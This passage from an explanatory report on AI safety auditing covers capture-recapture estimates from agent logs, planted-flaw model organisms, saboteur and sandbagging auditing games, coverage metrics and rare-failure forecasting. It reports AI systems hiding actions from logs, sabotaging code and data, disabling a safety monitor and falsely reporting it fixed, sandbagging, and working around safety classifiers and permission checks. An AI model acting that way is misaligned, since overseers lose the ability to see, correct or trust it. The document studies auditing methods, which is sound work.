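The calculation treats the two logs as one reviewer and the final state as the other. In a typical run of 330 actions, roughly 165 would appear in both the logs and the final state, 110 only in the logs and 33 only in the final state. The estimated number of actions that appear in neither is 110 × 33 / 165 = 22.

Theodoro planned 300 such runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, many of them on a laptop that was low on battery or had gone to sleep. In 269 of the remaining 277, the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true number of actions. The central estimate was typically off by about 4 actions, while combining the records missed about 22. If the excluded runs count as failures, the success rate drops from 97 to 90 percent, too low to show that the method met the target of more than 90 percent.

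The interval's accuracy depended on including the final state. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, because an outage that removed an action from one log usually removed it from the other. The logs therefore tended to miss the same actions, much as the two reviewers tended to miss the same failures.

Theodoro identified six conditions for relying on the estimate. The first is that no trusted counter already numbers every action, since the count would then be available without an estimate. The table shows how often the interval contained the true number when one of the other five conditions failed:

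| Condition | What went wrong | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the same action can be matched exactly | Matching relied on what the action did instead of an identification number | 89% in one setting, 40% in another |
| At least two logs list every action separately and don't lose whole batches at once | The agent ran most actions through scripts that no log broke down | 76% |
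| One record is of a different kind from the others | Only the two request logs were available | 4% |
| Actions missing from the logs are as visible in that record as other actions are | The logs lost 20 percent more of the actions that the final state couldn't show | 19% |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | The logs lost 12 actions in a row at a time | 56% |

The 4 percent comes from the main experiment, and the rest comes from simulated losses in earlier experiments. Without such problems, the simulations succeeded about 95 percent of the time.

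The drop to 19 percent is the most worrying because the intervals hardly widened, so nothing in the output indicated a problem. A deceptive agent could cause such a drop by hiding its most harmful actions from the logs and then undoing their visible effects. Theodoro's main experiment tested only one technical setup and didn't include an agent that tampered with its logs. The conditions are therefore most useful as questions to ask about a system's design before trusting the estimate.

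### Security audits with several lenses

Capture-recapture can also estimate how complete an AI security audit is. Theodoro cites VSAT, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima about language models that audit web applications through several "lenses". Capture-recapture treats each lens as a separate search.

If the same model applies every lens, it may miss the same flaws each time, which would make the estimated total number of flaws too low. But lenses that focus on different kinds of flaws will find fewer flaws in common than independent searches would, which makes the estimate too high.

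The second effect can be large. Suppose an application has 100 flaws, half involving passwords and half involving databases. An auditor using a password lens finds 60 percent of the password flaws and 10 percent of the database flaws, and an auditor using a database lens does the reverse. Each finds 35 flaws, but on average only 6 of them are flaws that both found. The estimated total is 35 × 35 / 6, or about 204, so the auditors would think they had found 31 percent of the flaws when they had found 64 percent.

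If the application also had 104 flaws that the model couldn't recognize through either lens, the estimate would be exactly right, but only because the two errors canceled out. An auditor could not tell from the overlap that this had happened. Running each lens with a different model and estimating each kind of flaw separately would reduce both errors.

### A user's chance of meeting an undiscovered defect

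The number of missed failure types is a poor guide to how many people they will affect. Ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the Good–Turing formula to reports from pre-release software testers. If *s* defects each appear in exactly one of *n* reports, the proposed upper bound on the chance that a user will meet an unreported defect is *s*/*n*.

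The formula treats every defect reported once as if it came from an endless supply of defects that never repeat. Some of those defects are more common than that and happened to appear only once, so the formula tends to overstate the risk. It doesn't require an estimate of how many defects exist or how common each one is.

But the result is an upper bound only on average. In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the formula's estimates averaged 29.3 percent, slightly above the true average risk of 27.7 percent. The estimate was at or above the true risk in only 53 percent of individual simulations. A developer who wants a limit that is rarely too low would have to add a margin for chance, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also suggest.

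The formula needs a record of each encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports. Many public bug databases have a single entry for each defect, no matter how many people have met it, so every defect would count as seen once and the estimated risk would be 100 percent. Counting sessions in which nothing went wrong also helps. If 12 defects each appear once among 200 reports, the bound is 6 percent, but if those reports came from 1,000 sessions, it is 1.2 percent per session.

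Some defects hide others. If a program crashes when someone opens a menu, nobody can reach the defects inside that menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound still holds, because the hidden defects can't affect more users than the crash does. This is true of the software as it stands. But a crash that many testers have reported adds nothing to *s*, and once the developer fixes it, all the users it affected can reach the defects behind it. Similarly, if an AI developer retrains a model to remove a known failure, the old counts no longer describe the model that users will get.

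## Planting known failures to measure what auditors miss

Planting failures in the material and counting how many the reviewers find can expose a shared blind spot that comparing their lists can't reveal. The test needs only one reviewer, because the person who planted the failures knows how many there are.

The idea of planting known failures came to programming from air defense. Operators of SAGE, an American radar network, watched their screens for long stretches in case something very rare appeared. The system kept them alert by showing them artificial aircraft, and it measured how many they noticed. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed a similar test for overconfident programmers, in which a system would secretly add errors to their code. Two years later, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained, a method now known as error seeding.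 Airports also use this principle, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them.

### Fifteen out of twenty

Suppose a company adds 20 failures to a pile of AI transcripts. Reviewers who don't know which failures are planted find 15 of them, along with 45 natural ones. They have caught 75 percent of the planted failures. If they are equally good at catching natural failures, the 45 they found are 75 percent of the natural total. With *S* planted failures, *s* of them found, and *n* natural failures found, the estimated natural total is

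*N* = *n* / (*s* / *S*) = 45 / (15 / 20) = 60

About 15 natural failures are therefore still missing. This is the fish calculation again, with the planted failures as the marked fish.

Twenty planted failures give only a rough estimate. With 15 of 20 found, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 51 to 91 percent, so the total number of natural failures could be from about 49 to 88. If the company had planted 80 failures and the reviewers had found 60, the range for the total would shrink to about 54 to 70. Both ranges for the total are slightly too narrow, because luck also affects how many natural failures the reviewers find.

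A more serious problem is that natural failures may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. If *k* is the catch rate for natural failures divided by the catch rate for planted ones, the estimate becomes

*N* = *n* / (*k* × *s* / *S*)

| Natural failures compared with planted ones | Catch rate for natural failures | Estimated natural total | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as easy to find | 90% | 50 | 5 |
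| Equally easy | 75% | 60 | 15 |
| Three-quarters as easy | 56% | 80 | 35 |
| Half as easy | 38% | 120 | 75 |
| A quarter as easy | 19% | 240 | 195 |

The reviewers' results are the same in every row. Planting more failures would improve the estimate of the catch rate for planted failures, but it wouldn't help establish *k*.

Planting is most attractive for rare failures, which random samples seldom contain. A company that expects only a handful of serious failures in 100,000 transcripts can plant 20 more. But that makes serious failures more common, and people tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. To keep failures as rare as one in 500 transcripts, the company would have to spread the 20 over at least 10,000 transcripts. It also can't plant a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

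Researchers have planted errors in individual AI outputs, as in the EduPanel study, but an alignment auditor has to judge a whole model. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw and call it a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study as stand-ins for other species.

### Models with a planted flaw

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors with such a model. During training, an AI called a reward model often scores another model's answers. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models do make these mistakes, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit why. The model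 also exploited the other five, which the researchers took as evidence that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After some open-ended investigation, they learned of one odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding a small part of the training data that described the reward models' mistakes. The best team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

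If each team is one trial, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also studied the same model. Anthropic cautions that a real flaw might not be traceable to a small set of documents. An ordinary search of the training data for texts about unwanted AI behavior also turned up the crucial documents. Because every team received a flawed model, the exercise could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report a flaw in a sound one.

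People can play a game like this only once, because afterward they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic described three AI auditing agents that it had built and tested on models with planted flaws.

The first agent played the same game as the four teams and won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. Both rates may be lower on other models, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. The second agent builds a test for a behavior that researchers specify. In 88 percent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

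The third agent, which looks for any concerning behavior without being told what to expect, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, a recall of 70 percent (confidence interval 35 to 93 percent). It also produced many transcripts that were only potentially concerning, and a person had to review them all. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the second and third agents both struggled with subtle behaviors, such as self-promotion, and with behaviors that are hard to trigger. If natural flaws are mostly like these, 70 percent overestimates the share the agent would catch.

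AuditBench allows a more detailed comparison because it has four versions of each of its 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues created them by combining two ways of teaching a model the behavior, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, with two ways of training the model not to confess. Averaged over all the auditing tools, the AI auditor identified the behavior in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest version and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

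That difference would greatly change an estimate of undiscovered flaws. If an auditor has found ten natural flaws across a company's models, the catch rate for the easiest version implies a total of about 19, and the rate for the hardest implies 45. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which version best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing auditors on many kinds.

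The training method also affected which tools were useful. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts overall. The best tool, which has a helper model write the beginnings of many texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. But on the hardest version, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate. An auditing team that tested its tools only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how much they help on harder ones.

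One tool lowered the auditor's success rate to 22.3 percent. It alters a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but the altered models often reported flaws they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. In other cases the auditor had the right evidence but misread it. For example, summaries of one model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which was the planted behavior, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

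### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to help develop later ones, so a model trying to harm the company would have many opportunities. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would detect such a model.

The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work, and used it as one of two benign models. The other had extra training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The researchers trained three more models to sabotage Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They called these models "overt" saboteurs because they did not train them to evade an audit. One learned from examples of blatant sabotage, and the other two mostly from subtler examples.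 On coding tasks from Anthropic's customers, fewer than 1 percent of those two models' responses were clear sabotage.

Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent, Petri, first tested the five models with the same settings as in a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

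Without Bowman, the automated agent would have found only one of the three saboteurs. The agent summarizes and scores each transcript, then combines the results into an overall report and average scores for the model. Both the report and the averages exposed the blatant saboteur. The other two had also committed clear sabotage and even stated that they intended to. The agent nearly always recognized this in its notes on individual transcripts, but the overall report left it out, and the averages looked no worse than those of the benign models.

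Some invented numbers show how an average can hide such evidence. Suppose 20 of a model's 2,000 transcripts get a score of 9 out of 10 for misbehavior, and the other 1,980 average 3. The overall average is

(20 × 9 + 1,980 × 3) / 2,000 = 3.06

Without the 20 worst transcripts, it would be 3.00. All five models in the study sometimes misbehaved erratically, which could easily produce a larger difference than that between two benign models.

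Bowman avoided the problem by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Scores for bizarre behavior were especially useful. In one of the transcripts that exposed a saboteur, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and other misbehavior, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The agent's recall was therefore one in three alone and three in three with Bowman. As with the three incidents that Anthropic's newer monitors caught, finding three out of three shows only that recall is above about 37 percent. The reason the agent failed is more useful to know. Its searches had found the evidence, but its method of summarizing then obscured it.

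### How sure the auditors were

Bowman also gave a probability that each model was a saboteur, which auditors rarely do in published studies. The probability was more than 97 percent for the three real saboteurs and less than 50 percent for the two benign models. Bowman added of the saboteurs, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." Some suspicion of the benign models was reasonable, since one had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

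Another team of auditors was just as sure of itself and mostly wrong. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest run by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is during tests. The auditors, a team of three or four people, received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They spent up to 160 person-hours on a first round without training the models. In a second round they had up to 80 more and could train the models to see whether their performance improved. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that they stated for each model:

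| Model | What it was | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After the first round, the auditors gave four of the models a more than 90 percent chance of sandbagging, but only one of the four was. They also wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger they had missed. In the second round, training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. But the auditors became less suspicious of Oak, although they hadn't had time to train it on the hacking task where it was hiding its ability.

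Neither study asked auditors what share of the bad models they expected to catch. Their answers nevertheless imply a figure, by the same formula that the TREC teams used to estimate recall. After the first round, the five probabilities add up to 3.96, so the auditors should have expected about four sandbaggers. The four models they flagged account for 3.71 of that. Their implied recall was

3.71 / 3.96 = 94 percent

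They flagged one of the two sandbaggers, so their actual recall was 50 percent. After the second round, the implied recall was 74 percent, but they had again caught one of two. In the saboteur study, Bowman's answers imply a recall of at least 74 percent, and the actual recall was 100 percent.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether AI auditors overestimate their recall, but it covers only one team that did and one person who did not. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the sandbagging team exaggerated its probabilities. To win, the team had to put every sandbagger at 90 percent or more and every benign model at 50 percent or less. That gave it a reason to report a 75 percent suspicion as 92 percent, but no reason to put Cedar as low as 25 percent, since 50 percent would have been low enough. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, caution in their commentary *Auditing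 games for sandbagging paper* that ten models (five of them from an easier practice game) and a single team are too few to estimate detection rates.

Bowman's three confident judgments were all correct, but that is weak evidence of good calibration. Someone who is right only 80 percent of the time when 97 percent confident would still get all three right about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Bad models were also far more common in these contests than they are likely to be in real audits. If an auditor starts out thinking a model is 50 percent likely to be a saboteur and ends at 97 percent, the evidence has multiplied the odds by about 32. If the auditor had started at 1 percent, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only about 25 percent. The saboteurs' written statements of intent were probably stronger evidence than that, so Bowman might have reached a high probability in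 a real audit too, but an auditor with more ambiguous evidence might not.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

All these catch rates come from flaws that researchers created, so the estimate for natural flaws depends on *k*, the ratio between the catch rates for planted and natural flaws. Planted flaws could plausibly be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a model on one subject, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually throughout training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviors and found that this brief training often left traces in a model's internal activity. These traces revealed the subject of the training even when the model was processing unrelated text. An auditor who relies on them may be good at finding planted flaws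 but bad at finding natural ones.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method, meant to be more realistic, worked the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 11 percent of the time in those trained with the more realistic method.

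If natural flaws are like the quirks from that method, *k* for this tool is roughly a quarter. But Szablewski and colleagues studied models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies release. The easiest and hardest training methods also differed by quirk and by tool, so no single value of *k* could correct all planted tests.

Some features of the saboteur study made the auditor's task easier. The saboteurs sometimes sabotaged work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues also suspect that the way the models were trained may have led them to state their intent openly. They expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove sabotage.

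Other features made the task harder. Even the benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well as it did, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. In the sandbagging contest, a red team was trying to defeat the auditors. This imitates a malicious developer fairly well, but it may be too severe a test for flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and Bloom add that, unlike their planted sandbaggers, a natural one would probably have to reason about when to hold back, and auditors might be able to read that reasoning. But a natural sandbagger might also actively resist attempts to reveal its abilities.

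Crude planting can make a flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point to a published set of models that had learned to give only one-word answers on certain decisions. When asked to explain a decision, a model like this might give no reasons, so the auditor would miss a clue that a normal model would provide.

Wang and colleagues also trained and audited 163 models with planted biases in answering medical questions, and compared each with the model it was made from. Audits uncovered more about racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. The correlations were moderate, at 0.49 and −0.40 for a tool that reads internal activity, and they don't prove that realism caused the difference, but they suggest that making planted models more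 natural could raise or lower the catch rate.

Auditors may also behave differently in a test. The four teams in the 2025 exercise knew that something was wrong with their model, and Bowman knew that some of the five might be saboteurs. People who expect to find a flaw are likely to search longer and to treat odd behavior as a clue. In a routine audit, where most of what they examine is harmless, they may be quicker to explain an oddity away. Expecting a flaw can also cause false alarms, and may be part of why the sandbagging team accused three benign models. But a test with a short time limit may understate what auditors can catch. Bowman had only two hours, and a real audit with more time might catch flaws that a contest would count as missed.

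Anthropic's later experience shows that an audit's success at catching one type of flaw may be a poor guide to how well it catches another. The saboteur study concluded that the company's audit would probably notice a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The company's audits later failed to warn of the hacking incidents. The study's perfect score did not cover the kind of recklessness behind those incidents, because nobody had planted it.

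Companies could make planted failures more realistic by copying natural ones. Failures that reviewers have already found are likely to be easier to catch than average, so failures that came to light in other ways, such as through a user's complaint or a security alarm, are a better model for what reviews miss.

Where failures are common enough for random sampling, a company can also measure *k* directly. The elusion test in the running example put the reviewers' recall of natural failures at about 29 percent. If the same reviewers had caught 75 percent of planted failures, *k* would be 0.29 / 0.75, or about 0.4. The company could then apply that ratio to rarer failures of a similar kind, but only by assuming that the ratio stays the same. An alignment auditor has no comparable way to measure *k*, because there is no large collection of released models whose hidden flaws are already known.

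## What coverage figures and clean test results can establish

Reports on AI safety tests rarely include a catch rate measured with planted failures. They are more likely to describe how widely the developer tested and how few failures appeared. This information is useful, but it doesn't show what share of the failures the tests found.

### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of a listed set of inputs, categories or conditions that testing touched. Testers of software and AI systems use at least five versions of it:

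| Coverage of | What testers count | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A risk taxonomy | Categories on a list of risks, such as privacy or bias, that have at least one test | Risks missing from the list, and how hard the tests were |
| Personas or languages | Kinds of simulated user, or languages, that appear in the prompts | Whether real users of that kind would write such prompts |
| Code | Lines or branches of a program that ran during testing | Whether anyone checked that the result was right |
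| Internal units | Artificial neurons whose activity passed a threshold at least once | Combinations of neurons, and whether the output was wrong |
| Embedding space | How widely prompts spread out when software places texts with similar meanings close together | Areas that no prompt reached, and differences between neighboring prompts |

Code coverage is of little use for testing a language model, because almost every prompt runs the same code with different numbers. It is more useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that carries out an agent's commands.

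Tests can cover every item on several lists and still miss most combinations of those items. Suppose a developer lists 20 risk categories, 10 languages and 8 personas. Twenty well-chosen prompts can touch every item, so coverage of each list is 100 percent. But there are 1,600 combinations, and the developer has tried only 20 of them, or 1.25 percent. A model that gives dangerous medical advice only to teenagers writing in Polish would probably pass these tests.

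Some gaps never show up because nobody listed what the tests should cover. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most AI red-teaming uses only English and concentrates on models, neglecting the larger systems that contain them. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends writing a specification before testing starts, with a minimum number of tests for each category and a target range of difficulty. Otherwise, a category can count as covered after one easy prompt.

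### From 95 percent coverage to 19 percent recall

Testing a category doesn't mean finding the failures in it. Suppose an AI system has one failure in each of 20 categories. Testers cover 19 categories, and in each they have a 20 percent chance of catching the failure. Their coverage is 95 percent, but their expected recall is

0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent

Testing the last untested category would raise recall only to 20 percent. Doubling the chance of catching each failure in the categories already tested would raise it to 38 percent.

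Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If *fᵢ* is the share of all failures that belong to category *i*, and *cᵢ* is the chance of catching each of them (zero if nobody tests the category), then

expected recall = *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + … + *fₖcₖ*

If half the failures were in the one untested category, recall would be 10 percent, but coverage would still be 95 percent. Developers know which categories they tested, but they would need planted failures or random samples to estimate *c*. They can't know *f* without knowing where the missed failures are.

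### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined whether software tests with higher coverage detect more faults. They built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, introduced many small faults into the programs, and counted how many each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected more, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict detection any better. They concluded that coverage is good for finding code that has not been tested enough but should not be a target.

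Later results are more favorable to coverage, but not enough to make it a substitute for recall. In 2015, Pavneet Singh Kochhar and colleagues studied real bugs in two programs and found that coverage correlated moderately with bug detection in one and strongly in the other. In 2022, Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman compared ten fuzzers on 24 programs. Fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs, but the fuzzer with the highest coverage did not necessarily find the most.

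The evidence for coverage as a measure of testing is worse for neural networks. In the 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues mostly answered no. Tests they generated to activate more neurons found fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs.

For language models, embeddings can at least show whether test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. They therefore cover a narrow range, and adding more of the same kind would not widen it. But most of the users were not trying to cause harm, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers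 write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

### What a thousand clean tests are worth

Suppose a developer thinks it is as likely as not that a model has a certain failure, which would occur once in 10,000 uses. The developer runs 1,000 tests that resemble real use and sees nothing wrong. A model with the failure would pass all 1,000 tests about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a model without it would always pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence. If *π* is the probability before testing, *p* the failure's rate and *n* the number of clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the failure exists:

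*π*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*π*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *π*)

| Clean tests | If the failure occurs once in 100 uses | If it occurs once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 47.5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% | 26.9% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0% | 4.7% |

The same 1,000 clean tests nearly rule out the common failure but barely change the odds of the rare one. If the grader overlooks half of the failures, the probability that the system has the rare failure is still 48.8 percent after those tests.

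Failures this rare occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Monitoring of the company's internal use found them in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A test of 1,000 similar tasks would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one such case.

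Clean results can also come from a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject, because such a model will pass every test that counts only harmful answers. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore advises including harmless prompts that the model should answer.

### Kaur's limit on benchmarks

Kaur asks a slightly harder question than whether a failure exists. Safety reports often claim that a new model is safer than an older one, so the calculation compares an elevated rate of harm, *p*, with an acceptable rate half as high. A clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by

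((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first, a test with that many prompts would change the probability of an elevated rate as follows:

| Elevated rate of harm | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

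A clean result is strong evidence against a harmful-answer rate of one in 100 but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. For rare harms, a single harmful answer is much more informative than a clean result. Kaur correctly calculates that the two carry equal weight at a rate of about one in 750, and that above this rate the clean result is the stronger evidence. At one in 100, however, finding only one harmful answer in 520 also suggests that the model is acceptable, because an elevated rate would produce about five and an acceptable rate about 2.6.

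To cut the odds of an elevated rate to a tenth, a developer needs 458 clean results at a rate of one in 100, 4,602 at one in 1,000 and 46,049 at one in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. A clean test of that size could not even halve the odds of an elevated rate for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. If a company could run a million prompts, that threshold would be about one in 720,000. Both the prompt limit and the rates of harm are assumptions, so the calculations show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is.

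Kaur examined eight public test collections with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts and a 12 percent chance on 2,100. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 520 prompts would still limit the rate of harmful answers to about one in 174, which is a much more modest finding than "no harmful outputs".

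Similar prompts weaken the evidence. If the prompts come in groups of *m* variations on a theme, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* prompts carry roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274. The 7 percent in the table would become about 20 percent.

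Red teams that adapt their attacks can avoid the limit, but only if their attacks distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign gets a harmful answer from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model that had a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, that chance falls to 10 percent. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower it as much, at a harmful-answer rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the chance only to 40 percent, even though it still succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe ones.

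When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, the prompts are not independent tests, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. To learn how often the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, the developer needs a model known to be unsafe, such as one with a planted flaw.

### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered the requirement that some aircraft systems fail no more than once in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that a system meets this requirement, engineers would have to run it for about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, without a failure.

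They also calculated what a shorter test can support. If testers start with no idea how reliable a system is and see no failures in *t*₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has a 50 percent chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. If the same reasoning applies to conversations with an AI model, then after a million clean test conversations the model has a 50 percent chance of getting through the next million without a failure, and about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through the next billion.

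The result assumes that the tester starts with no idea how likely a failure is. Someone with good reason to think a failure is impossible can be much more confident after the same test. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such reasons, including mathematical proofs and the record of similar products, and concluded that none could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours. AI developers can test faster by running many copies of a model at once, but they have weaker proofs and a shorter record.

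### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can learn more from a clean test by measuring how likely each prompt was to cause a failure. A model may refuse a harmful request in every answer the developer sees, yet have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

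They assume that if *p*(*n*) is the probability for the riskiest one in *n* prompts, then for large *n*

−log *p*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *c* and *b* are constants estimated from the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies the logarithm by the same fraction. Here is an invented example in which the fraction is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Log₁₀ of the highest probability | Highest probability | Source |
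|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72 percent were. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores.

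Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, such as a particular statement of how to make chlorine gas. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that this was a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, which would have taken a lot of computation to measure. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

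The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the worst-case forecast was too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

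Their explanation is that the most dangerous prompts may be of a kind too rare to appear in the test. In another experiment, optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line through its riskiest prompts describes only ordinary ones. As with the falling rate of discovery, easy failures hide the hard ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This greatly improved the forecasts, but their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and the method needs examples of the rare prompts.

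Researchers can instead make failures common on purpose and correct for it afterward, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose they alter a model so that it gives harmful answers in 200 of 1,000 samples, and the original model is a million times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then about 0.2 divided by a million, or one in five million, which is too low for ordinary testing to measure with 1,000 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the altered model must make every kind of failure more likely, and by similar amounts. If the original can fail in a way that the altered model rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum add that producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

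### Replaying real conversations

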